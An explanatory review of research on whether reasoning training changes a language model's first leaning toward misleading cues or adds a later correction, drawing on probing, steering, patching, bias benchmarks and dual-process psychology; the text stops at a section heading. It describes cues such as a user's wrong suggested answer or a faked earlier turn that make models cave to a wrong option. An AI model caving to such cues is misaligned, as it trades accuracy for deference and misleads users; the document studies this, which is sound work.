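# Does reasoning training change a language model's first response to misleading cues, or add a later correction?

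## The question and the two accounts

Developers train large language models into two broad kinds of assistant. An instruct model answers directly or after brief reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Both can make mistakes because of a misleading cue, which is text in the prompt that pushes a model toward a wrong answer without giving evidence for it. Reasoning models often follow such cues less than instruct models do. Reasoning training may have changed the answer a model leans toward before it starts to reason, or it may have left that leaning unchanged and added reasoning that overrides it.

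In *Fast logic?* (2017), the psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys give an example that misleads people and can be given to a model unchanged. A thousand people attend an event, 995 of them I.T. technicians and 5 of them professional boxers. All you know about one attendee is that they are strong. Is this person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? The stereotype of the strong boxer is the cue, and "boxer" is the lure, the specific wrong answer that the cue points to. Being strong is slight evidence that the person is a boxer, but technicians outnumber boxers by 199 to 1. Even if nine in ten boxers and only one in five technicians were strong, the chance that the person is a boxer would be about 2%.

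Other cues, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B" under a multiple-choice question, carry no evidence. After such a cue, a model often gives the cued wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly without the cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this caving in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. A broader measure is the lure rate, the share of items on which a model gives the lure.

An instruct model that answers the boxer question immediately can only give the answer it already favours, right or wrong. A reasoning model that ends on "technician" may have favoured that answer as soon as it had processed the question, in which case the chain of thought only spelled out the numbers behind it. Or it may have favoured "boxer" at first and switched once the chain of thought brought in the 995 and the 5. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, since the model may have favoured "boxer" throughout,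 or started on "technician" and switched to the stereotyped answer while reasoning.

The difference matters in practice because users can now set the reasoning effort of many models anywhere from none to high, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). With reasoning switched off, a model should keep most of its resistance to misleading cues if training changed its first response, but lose it if that resistance comes from a later correction during reasoning.

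Most of the evidence about models' internal workings comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Several of the key studies did not test misleading cues, so their results bear on the question only indirectly.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Models of the size discussed here have a few dozen layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads, which are components within the layers, copy information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the vector at the last position can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model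 converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

That trip through the layers is one forward pass, and it produces one token. To produce the next token, the model runs again with its previous output added to the input. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare this growing text to the notepad on which a person works out a sum. A single pass has a fixed number of steps, but a chain of thought lets the model write down an intermediate result and build on it.

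A model's initial disposition is the answer it leans toward after reading the prompt and before writing any reasoning. Researchers can look for it in the model's state at the last prompt token, the final position of the prompt. It is easy to measure when an instruct model faces a multiple-choice question. Gupta and colleagues compare the probabilities of the option letters at that token. In the instruct models and training checkpoints they checked, the option favored there matched the answer the model went on to write on 94% to 100% of prompts.

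A first guess is harder to measure in reasoning models because they begin with a chain of thought instead of an answer letter. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this by closing the chain of thought before it began and making the model answer immediately. They collected 64 direct answers per question because the model may lean towards several answers. On a letter-counting task in Chinese, the majority direct answer of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was correct 55.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% after full reasoning. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the figures were 3.3% and 76.7%. These questions contained no misleading cues, but the results show that a reasoning model can have a first guess, that it can be measured, and that it is often wrong.

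Four other tools examine or alter the state itself. The logit lens sends the vector from a middle layer straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers, to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations, such as whether the model is heading for the lure. A probe can be accurate without reading the intended information. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports perfect accuracy from a probe that had learned only the format of the task.

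Even a valid probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does. The experimenter adds a chosen direction, often one found by a probe, to the activations and checks whether behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces part of the activations with those from another run. For example, Gupta and colleagues run a question with and without its cue, then copy the output of one attention head from the uncued run into the cued one. If the answer returns to the correct option, that head was carrying some of the cue's effect.

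### What reasoning training rewards

Developers make reasoning models mainly by two methods, distillation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Distillation here means supervised training of a smaller model on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote. In RLVR, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe supervised training followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant approach since DeepSeek-R1.

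The training objectives don't determine whether the initial disposition changes, because neither method scores it. RLVR scores the answer that comes after the reasoning, and distillation scores the reasoning text. Under RLVR, a model that leans toward "boxer" at the last prompt token but always recovers would earn full reward, so the reward doesn't push that leaning to change. But training adjusts the same weights that compute the initial disposition, so the disposition may well shift as a side effect.

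### Two meanings of "early"

Claims that a model settles its answer "early" are common in this literature. "Early" can mean in the early layers of a single forward pass or in the early tokens of a long output. Hu and colleagues survey work that uses both senses. One finding is that reasoning models distinguish hard problems from easy ones in their early layers. Another, which concerns tokens, is that steering works best after the model has finished setting out the problem.

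The gap between the two is large. When Dang and colleagues gave AIME 2024 problems to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model, its outputs averaged about 10,800 tokens, and the first complete answer appeared around token 5,000. Token 200 is early in such an output, but by then the model has already run 200 forward passes, each able to build on the text so far. An answer that a probe finds there may already be a product of reasoning.

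The initial disposition forms before the model outputs any token, but not necessarily in the early layers. Suppose that at the last prompt token the middle layers favour "boxer" and the final layers favour "technician". The model has displaced the lure before writing any reasoning, so its initial disposition is "technician".

### The flip account and the correction account

According to the flip account, reasoning training changes the model's initial disposition, so that it no longer favours the lure. If this is right, a reasoning model should favour the lure less than its instruct counterpart at the last prompt token, and should do better when it has to answer without reasoning. Its chains of thought should also contain few reversals, because it would rarely start out favouring the lure.

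According to the correction account, reasoning training leaves the model's initial disposition in place, and the written reasoning overrides it. The reasoning model should then initially favour the lure about as much as the instruct model does, and cutting the reasoning off should make it favour the lure again. The favoured answer should change at some point in the chain of thought, though the text need not show the change explicitly.

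General findings about reasoning models are mixed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these models make no more use of their depth than their base models do, so their gains come from longer text rather than deeper computation per token. This fits correction. They also cite work in which reflection during a chain of thought mostly confirmed the answer already reached, while training on reflective text made the first attempt more accurate. This seems closer to a flip, but the "first attempt" here is the first answer within the written reasoning, which may come thousands of tokens after the prompt. None of this work was about misleading cues.

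There are two further possibilities. In the first, the initial disposition might remain readable but no longer influence the answer. A probe would still find "boxer" at the last prompt token, but the chain of thought would work the problem from the numbers and reach the same result whatever the probe had found. In correction, by contrast, the lure competes with the correct answer, and the reasoning has to override it and sometimes fails. Liu and Sreedhar report a hint of this first possibility in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. A probe direction steered an instruct model but gave no comparable control over its distilled sibling, although the distinction remained decodable there.

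A first guess may also lengthen the reasoning without often deciding its outcome. In tests by Dang and colleagues, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on questions where the first guess was further from the eventual answer. When they deleted the question from the prompt after R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had reached an answer, the model wrote roughly a third to a half less text from that point on. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, and it rose on the harder tasks. They interpret this as a sign that attention to the question keeps reviving the first guess.

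The remaining possibility is that training strengthens the cue's effect while reasoning more than offsets it. Gupta and colleagues found both effects in Tulu-3-8B, an open instruct model. Its final training stage, RLVR, increased the cue's effect on immediate answers. Letting the model reason first cut the rate of caving from 0.84 to 0.10 on arithmetic questions, where it could recompute the answer, and from 0.92 to 0.64 on knowledge questions, where it mostly could not. Tulu-3 does not write the long chains of thought of a reasoning model, so the result shows that the combination can occur, but not whether it is typical.

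### Why final answers cannot settle it

Some bookkeeping makes the difficulty exact. Let L be the final lure rate, after any reasoning, and p the initial lure rate, the share of items on which the initial disposition is the lure. Let c be the share of those lured starts that reasoning corrects, and h the share of the remaining, sound starts that reasoning corrupts into the lure. Then

L = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)h.

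The first term counts cases where the model initially favors the lure and still does after reasoning. The second counts cases where its first response is sound but it goes wrong while reasoning. "Corrected" means only that the model abandoned the lure. If a question has more than two options, the model may have switched to another wrong answer.

Take an instruct model that answers immediately and gives the lure on 40 questions in 100, and a reasoning model that gives it on 20. With invented numbers, all four possibilities produce that improvement:

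| What training did | p | c | h | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip: fewer lured starts | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Correction: same starts, half of them corrected | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Initial disposition readable but without influence | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stronger pull, more than offset by reasoning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

Separating the two accounts requires measuring p directly. Final answers supply only one number, and the accounts differ in three, so asking more questions would not help. In practice, a mixture of the two is likely.

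Rearranging the formula gives L = h + p(1 − c − h), where the bracket measures how much the final lure rate depends on the starting point. In the third row, the case without influence, the bracket is zero, so a model with those values would end on the lure 20% of the time from any start. A bracket well above zero does not establish influence, because it may only mean that some questions are misleading both at the start and during the reasoning. Interventions such as steering matter because they can help distinguish these explanations.

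The value of h is not always negligible. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) had current models simulate human personas on cognitive reflection tests, short puzzles that each bring a particular wrong answer, the lure, to mind. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the lure in a third of its answers on one test, and switching off its thinking removed most of the lures. Role-play is probably the reason, since a model imitating a fallible person may use its reasoning to produce that person's mistakes. Still, the reasoning was adding lures, which a measurement that assumed h = 0 would have missed.

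### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for years. Dual-process theories divide human thinking into fast, effortless intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman have defended the influential default-interventionist view, in which intuition produces an answer first and deliberation may then correct it. Like the correction account of language models, this view implies that people who get the boxer question right first thought "boxer" and then caught the mistake.

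Slower correct answers are consistent with this view, but they don't show that anyone thought of the wrong answer first. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook therefore used a two-response design in 2011. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. They rarely changed their answers, which suggested that those who gave a correct final answer had also given it first. However, some may have deliberated before giving their first answer.

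Bago and De Neys set out to close that gap in four experiments with 419 people. The first experiment relied on instructions alone. The others added a three-second deadline, which is about the time people need just to read the problem and click, or a pattern of dots to hold in memory, or both. On base-rate problems like the boxer question, where stereotype and numbers conflict, the pairs of answers fell out as follows:

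| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% |

These problems had two options, so every wrong answer was the lure, and the shares give p = 0.67, c = 0.15 and h = 0.10. Deliberation therefore corrected about one in seven lured first responses. Three quarters of the correct final answers had been correct from the first response, and the memory load and the deadline did not reduce the share of people who were right both times. Guessing does not explain the pattern, because people were right at both stages in about 90% of trials on control problems, where the stereotype and the numbers agreed.

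Later studies support the same view. *The smart intuitor* reports that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with correct first answers but at only 0.22 with the tendency to correct wrong ones. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* used questions with a false premise, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and found that people can notice the error without deliberating. It explains first answers as a contest between correct and incorrect intuitions, which fits a language model's graded probabilities fairly well.

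The nearest human counterpart to reasoning training is an experiment in *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021). It used versions of the best-known cognitive reflection puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants solved these puzzles in the two-response design before and after a short explanation of the solution. In the second study, the share of trials in which both responses were wrong fell from 85% to 36% in the trained group. The share in which both were right rose from 6% to 52%, while the share in which a wrong first response was corrected rose only from 7% to 10%.

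If we count every wrong answer as a lure, p halved from 0.92 to 0.46 and c rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The change in c alone would have reduced the wrong-both-times share to about 72%, while the change in p alone would have reduced it to about 43%. For these people and this puzzle, training worked mostly by changing the first answer (a flip).

None of this rules out deliberation before the first answer. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concedes that no deadline can guarantee its absence, because dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds separate intuition from deliberation. He also accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong intuition, and claims only that this is the less common route to a correct answer. The boundary is clearer in language models, because at the last prompt token a model has not yet written any reasoning. But a reasoning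 model may seldom have been trained to answer immediately, so a bad forced answer could reflect the unfamiliar format as much as the model's initial leaning.

The first experiments that gave language models cognitive reflection tests could not settle this question. Hagendorff and colleagues found that a late version of GPT-3 gave the lure, the intuitive but wrong answer, 80% of the time, while GPT-4 never did. When they told GPT-4 to answer without explanation, it gave the lure 10% of the time. GPT-4's first answers seem to have been better, but it was not a reasoning model in the present sense, and it differed from GPT-3 in many ways besides any training to reason.

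## Instruct and reasoning models compared on cognitive-bias questions

Liu and Sreedhar made the most direct comparison of instruct and reasoning models on questions with lures. They counted how often each model gave the lure and trained linear probes on the models' internal states before any output. They then used a probe's direction to push answers towards or away from the lure.

### The questions

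The benchmark has 470 items in 11 categories of cognitive bias, including framing effects, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. Its design is contrastive, like that of *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CogBias* presents each question once with the feature that triggers the bias and once without it, so any difference between the two responses points to that feature.

Base-rate neglect means letting a description outweigh the numbers, as in the boxer question. Swapping the numbers, to 995 boxers and 5 technicians, gives a control in which the stereotype and the numbers favor the same answer. Base-rate questions can favor the stereotyped answer strongly or weakly, so a lure rate depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Beucler, Charles and colleagues (2025) varied the base rates and the strength of the stereotype separately in a task with 151 people. Some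 participants went by the stereotype, some by the numbers, and a third group balanced the two.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Suppose Tom has long hair and owns three guitars. Is he more likely to be an accountant, or an accountant who plays in a band? The second option can't be more likely, because every accountant who plays in a band is an accountant. It is the lure because it fits the description better.

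Both kinds of question can be solved in a few lines of reasoning. The base-rate question includes the necessary numbers, and the conjunction question requires only noticing that one group contains the other.

### The models and their ancestry

Liu and Sreedhar compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model. They also compared the Instruct and Think versions of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo-3 models, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Finally, they tested a single model, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, with its thinking mode on and off.

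Both Llama models descend from the base Llama-3.1-8B, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Meta tuned that base into the Instruct model, and DeepSeek separately trained it on reasoning text from R1 to make R1-Distill, so the pair is not one model before and after reasoning training. Ward, Lin and colleagues use this shared ancestry when they steer R1-Distill with a direction taken from the base model's activations.

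The two models therefore share a base model, and a gap between them has two possible sources. Distillation may have removed lure answers that the base model would have given, or instruction tuning may have added some that it would not have given. The second possibility is serious because Huang and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning amplified certain biases. If the base model gave the lure as often as R1-Distill does, distillation would have had no effect on this measure, and Meta's instruction tuning would account for the whole gap.

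Qwen-3-8B avoids this problem because its weights stay the same when thinking is switched on. However, comparing the two modes shows only what reasoning adds when the model runs, not what training did to its initial disposition.

### Lure rates

The lure rates were as follows. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages and the 470 items.

| Model | Lure rate | Lures |
|---|---|---|
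| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.2% | 156 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.5% | 120 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 14.9% | 70 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 19.6% | 92 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 0.4% | 2 |

The gap between the two 32B models is not due to chance. Increasing size alone does not seem to reduce lure answers, since the larger OLMo Instruct model gave more of them than the smaller one.

The Llama gap is much less impressive, at 36 items, or about two and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. It also depends on the scoring. Liu and Sreedhar got these two figures by rescoring only the final answers in the saved outputs, and they warn that lure rates vary with the scorer and with the part of the benchmark it covers. A chain of thought may well mention the lure to reject it, and a scorer that searched the whole output could count that as choosing the lure.

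The improvement was also uneven across categories. R1-Distill remained highly vulnerable on base-rate and conjunction items, even though a short calculation or a point of logic should settle them.

The formula from the previous section gives the share of lured starts that reasoning would have to correct in each pair. Suppose that a reasoning model starts out lured as often as its instruct sibling ends up lured, and that its reasoning never adds a lure. Then h = 0, and the share corrected is c = 1 − L/p. This is 1 − 0.255/0.332, or 23%, for R1-Distill and 98% for OLMo-3 32B Think.

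A correction rate of 98% is high but possible, since reasoning cut DeepSeek-R1's errors by about the same proportion in the letter-counting task of Dang and colleagues. A flip in the first response would explain the OLMo result equally well, as would a flip on half the items and very good correction on the rest. The calculation's starting point is also rough, because an instruct model may reason briefly before it answers, which would make its final lure rate different from its initial one.

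### Why fewer lures need not mean more correct answers

Each response is classed as correct, a lure, or other. The "other" category includes wrong options besides the lure, refusals, answers the scorer cannot read, and chains of thought that run out of space before reaching an answer. OLMo-3 32B Think's lure rate was 19.2 points lower than that of its instruct counterpart, but its accuracy would not have risen if all of those responses had moved into the "other" category. Liu and Sreedhar therefore analyse accuracy and other responses alongside the lure rate, rather than treating a suppressed lure as a correct answer.

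*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave models decision scenarios with numbered options, and Qwen3-Instruct replied with a raw quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number in 7.2% of its responses. A pilot run had also shown that long reasoning could cut off the visible answer unless the token limit reserved room for it. Missing answers of this kind particularly affect reasoning models, and would lower their lure rates even if their judgement had not improved.

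### Tests in which reasoning models do no better

Kraishan's main result suggests that reasoning models are not generally more resistant to bias. Kraishan tested reasoning models and non-reasoning counterparts from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 30 managerial scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came with and without a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number, and the model chose an option on a scale. The bias score is the average shift that the manipulation causes, as a share of the scale's length. Reasoning models shifted slightly more in all four families. The pooled difference was 0.031, about a third of a step on an 11-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not reliable, and it does not resemble the OLMo-3 gap.

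However, the two studies measured different things. Kraishan counted a shift in either direction as bias, and on most of the six biases the models shifted in the opposite direction from people, which does not amount to falling for a lure. On loss aversion, Kraishan notes that a decision-maker who simply maximised expected value would show the same reversal.

Anchoring is the bias most like a misleading cue. In an anchoring question, an irrelevant number pulls the estimate towards itself. This happened in all seven models, by about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. Anchoring questions contain little that a model can use to check the anchor, whereas the boxer question contains the figures needed to reject the stereotype. Gupta and colleagues found a similar difference in Tulu-3, where reasoning reduced caving far more on arithmetic than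 on knowledge questions. But R1-Distill had trouble with base-rate questions, so having something to calculate is not enough to prevent bias.

Stereotypes may be part of that trouble. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares instruct models with distilled ones and finds that stereotyping rises after distillation, from 4.91% to 10.50% with benign prompts and from 1.82% to 8.75% with untargeted ones. Stronger stereotypes would make questions like the boxer one harder for a model to answer correctly.

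The stereotype can also enter during the reasoning. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) examines questions about age that distilled DeepSeek models got wrong and their instruct counterparts got right. The chain of thought often began by neutrally restating the context and relied on a stereotype only later. Chains that led to wrong answers also tended to have more steps. The pattern held at both 8 and 32 billion parameters.

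In the formula's terms, these look like cases of h, where reasoning corrupts a sound start. They come from a sample chosen because the distilled model had failed, so they do not show how common such cases are. The model may also already lean towards the stereotype when it writes a neutral opening sentence. Still, R1-Distill's lured answers on base-rate items could come from lured starts that reasoning failed to correct or from sound starts that it corrupted. The 23% correction rate calculated above assumes that reasoning added no lured answers. If it added some, then either it corrected more than 23% of the lured starts or there were fewer lured starts to begin with.

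### The steering test

In the steering test, Liu and Sreedhar added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its response:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector, v is the probe direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength and sign of the intervention. The intervention kept v and α fixed and continued during generation. It covered three categories in which the models had proved vulnerable.

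In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lure rate fell steadily from 69% at α = −5 to 31% at α = +5, a drop of 37.5 points before rounding. No outputs became incoherent. The direction therefore influences which answer this model gives.

The push had little effect on R1-Distill. Liu and Sreedhar tried four layers, including the one where its probe performed best, and the lure rate drifted up and down without a trend. At layer 31 it varied by 5.0 points over the whole sweep. If both models answered the same questions, the smallest number of items that fits all these percentages is 80. On 80 items, the push would have changed the number of lure answers by 30 in Llama and by at most 4 in R1-Distill. A linear probe could still read the bias distinction from R1-Distill's activations.

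Steering can change R1-Distill's behaviour in other cases. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used this method to manipulate specific reasoning behaviours in DeepSeek's distilled models, and the direction that Ward and colleagues took from base Llama made R1-Distill backtrack. So the bias direction must have failed for a more specific reason than a general resistance to steering.

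A little calculus separates the candidates. Let m be the margin by which the model finally favours the lure over the correct answer, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activations, the direction in which a small change would raise m fastest. For a small push,

Δm ≈ α (v · g) = α ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the probe direction and g. The effect is tiny if the final answer barely depends on these activations (small ‖g‖), if the probe direction misses the direction that matters (cos θ near zero), or if the push is too weak (small α). The probe's accuracy appears nowhere in the expression. A flat sweep reveals only that the product is small.

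### Does later reasoning override the direction?

We would expect a small ‖g‖ if the written reasoning decides the answer, since the final answer can follow from the numbers already set out in the chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found something comparable for refusal in the same model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The chain of thought helps determine whether the model refuses, and steering works better without it.

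This reading does not fit easily with how the experiment worked, though, because the push continued during the reasoning. If it favoured "boxer" at every step, it should have affected the reasoning as well as the first guess, and the text would have had to outweigh a push that was still affecting it.

R1-Distill often gave the lure in these categories, so its reasoning was not reliably leading it to the correct answer. Even if reasoning cancelled the effect of steering, the model could still answer "boxer". Cancellation alone therefore would not establish the correction account, which requires reasoning to overcome the lure. Repeating the sweep with the chain of thought closed at the start would fairly test whether cancellation occurred. If the lure rate then moved as it did in Llama, the reasoning must have been blocking the effect of steering.

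### Does R1-Distill use a different direction?

Many directions can separate two groups of activations about equally well, and the model's later layers may respond to none of them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) applied two methods of finding directions to medical errors in Llama-3.1-8B. The methods produced different vectors but sorted the errors into three types with almost the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing). As the title indicates, fixed steering did not correct the errors. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so a gap between what a probe can decode and what steering can change also occurs without reasoning training.

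Huang and colleagues found that bias directions in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.01, although steering reduced bias at similar rates in both models. This result gives little support to this reading, because networks that started from different random weights have no common coordinate system, and we would expect their directions to look unrelated. R1-Distill and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, started from the same base. Ward and colleagues' success with a base-model direction suggests that distillation left much of the shared coordinate system in place, though it may have changed which directions affect the answer to a bias question.

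A probe trained on contrastive items can learn to detect whether a question contains a lure, and a model could represent that information without leaning towards the lure. A person who knows the boxer puzzle well recognises the lure at once and still thinks "technician". If R1-Distill's probe detected this kind of information, its success would be compatible with a flip, and we would have no reason to expect that pushing along its direction would bring the lure answer back. Being able to decode the distinction is therefore weak evidence that the old leaning survives.

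### Was the push too weak?

The same α can have a large effect at one layer and a small effect at another, because the effect depends on how long the push is relative to the vector it is added to. A push of length 5 changes a vector of length 10 far more than one of length 200. In transformers, the residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so layer 31 is the last or second to last, depending on whether the count starts at zero. A push there would probably be small relative to the vector, and almost no layers would remain to process it before the model produced its next token.

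Further steering checks by Liu and Sreedhar also had no effect on R1-Distill's final answers, but they were uncalibrated and barely changed the model's predictions after the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was close to zero. This may be only because a reasoning model is likely to begin its chain of thought with much the same words whichever answer it favours. Still, when steering changes the predictions so little, its failure to change the answer is weak evidence about the direction.

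Huang and colleagues' results also point to scale as a factor. Gentle steering in the middle layers reduced social and response biases, but judgement biases, which include base-rate neglect, required strong steering in the early layers. This stronger steering lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores on tests of its other abilities by up to 19 points.

However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the same architecture and base as R1-Distill, and pushes of up to 5 moved its lure rate by 37.5 points. For scale alone to explain the contrast, distillation would need to have changed the length of the activations, or the model's sensitivity to them, by a large factor. This is possible, and measuring the activations would be an easy way to check. Until someone does, the steering result can't be used as evidence for either account.

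### The Qwen toggle and the limits of the result

With Qwen-3-8B, Liu and Sreedhar trained probes at the end of the prompt with thinking on and with thinking off. A probe from one mode did not transfer to the other. The chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's question, also differs between the modes. When thinking is off, it ends the prompt with an empty, already closed block of reasoning. This difference in format alone could have changed the activations, as it did in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. The failed transfer therefore does not by itself show that the model leans differently when it is about to reason, so Liu and Sreedhar do not claim to have found a bias direction that holds across templates.

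They also found that the linear separation between biased and unbiased cases changes along the chain of thought, though they do not interpret the changes as causal stages of reasoning. The finding gives a reason to doubt static steering, because a direction that fits the state before the first token may be a poor fit for the state 500 tokens later, even if both states carry the same information.

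They conclude only that a fixed probe direction at this scale can control Llama and fail to give comparable control over R1-Distill, even though a probe can still detect the distinction there. They leave open whether other interventions would succeed, including steering more layers at once, nonlinear methods, and steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate components. They also leave open steering that changes during generation and has a calibrated strength. Calibration could mean choosing α separately for each model so that steering changes each model's immediate predictions by the same amount. If R1-Distill's lure rate still stayed flat, weak steering would no longer be a good explanation.

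## Tulu-3 and OLMo-2: the pull of a wrong hint at each training stage

Comparing the two Llama models in the previous section could not show what a single training step did, because neither was made from the other. The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training its open model families Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, so the stages can be compared directly. Gupta and colleagues gave these checkpoints the same questions with and without a wrong hint, and looked for the parts of the network through which the hint affects the answer.

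Both pipelines train a base model in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The last stage is RLVR. Tulu-3-8B starts from Llama-3.1-8B, the same base as the two Llama models in the previous section. Both pipelines produce instruct models, not reasoning models, so they provide direct evidence about the effect of misleading cues but only indirect evidence about reasoning training.

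### Caving and susceptibility

The questions are multiple-choice and cover academic knowledge, everyday situations, logic and common misconceptions. Each has an uncued version and a cued version that points to a wrong option, X. There are four main types of cue:

| Cue | What it adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Suggested answer | A user's remark such as "I think the answer is X" |
| Prior commitment | A fake earlier turn in which the model has already answered X |
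| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact about option X |
| Wrong few-shot example | The same question earlier in the prompt, with X marked as correct |

The caving rate is the share of switches to X among the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility is the amount by which the cue raises the probability of X:

Δp(X) = p(X | cued prompt) − p(X | uncued prompt)

Suppose a hint raises the probability of X from 5% to 40%, while the correct answer stays ahead at 45%. The hint has not changed the model's answer, but susceptibility on that question is 0.35. Susceptibility can therefore show that a hint's pull is growing before it changes any answers.

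Gupta and colleagues compute both measures from the letter probabilities at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything, so both describe the model's initial disposition. The caving rate is close to the initial lure rate p from the first section, restricted to questions the model can answer.

### The heads that carry the cue

To find the attention heads involved, Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output from the uncued run. They ranked the heads by how many caved answers returned to the correct option, then patched the top eight together on other caved answers. In the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the test answers across the four cue types, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total. A few of Llama's test answers were also used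 to select its heads, so its figure may be slightly too high.

In Gemma-2-2b, one of the two remaining models, seven heads reversed 80% of the answers that a suggested answer had changed. In the other, Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%, so the effect there is spread over more heads.

To test whether the eight heads were a mixture, with a couple for each cue, Gupta and colleagues selected heads using three cue types and tested them on the fourth. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, these heads reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that the omitted cue had changed. A hint from the user and an irrelevant fact therefore seem to affect the answer largely through the same heads.

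Gupta and colleagues call some of these heads readers and others writers. A reader's strongest attention from the last prompt token usually falls on the letter of the cued option. A writer is a head that reverses many caved answers when patched, although its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. There is only weak evidence that readers pick up the letter and writers pass it on to the answer, as the names suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested this only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effects of random heads from the same layers.

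The reader label is ambiguous because the cued letter also appears among the answer options. A head may attend to that letter because the model is about to choose the option for some other reason. Even on prompts with no cue, the readers in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 attended most to the relevant letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model chose it, compared with 4% of the questions it answered correctly. The patching results do not depend on these labels.

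Gupta and colleagues tested whether assistant training had built cue-following into these heads by copying the base model's query and output weights for six of them into Tulu-3's SFT checkpoint. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. The copy did not lower the rate at which the checkpoint gave the cued answer, which was 0.80 before and 0.81 to 0.82 after. Copying weights can change this rate, since putting the SFT checkpoint's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 0.21 to 0.90. But the copied heads still received input from the tuned model's other layers, so training may have changed what reaches the heads rather than the heads themselves.

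### Why base models seemed to resist

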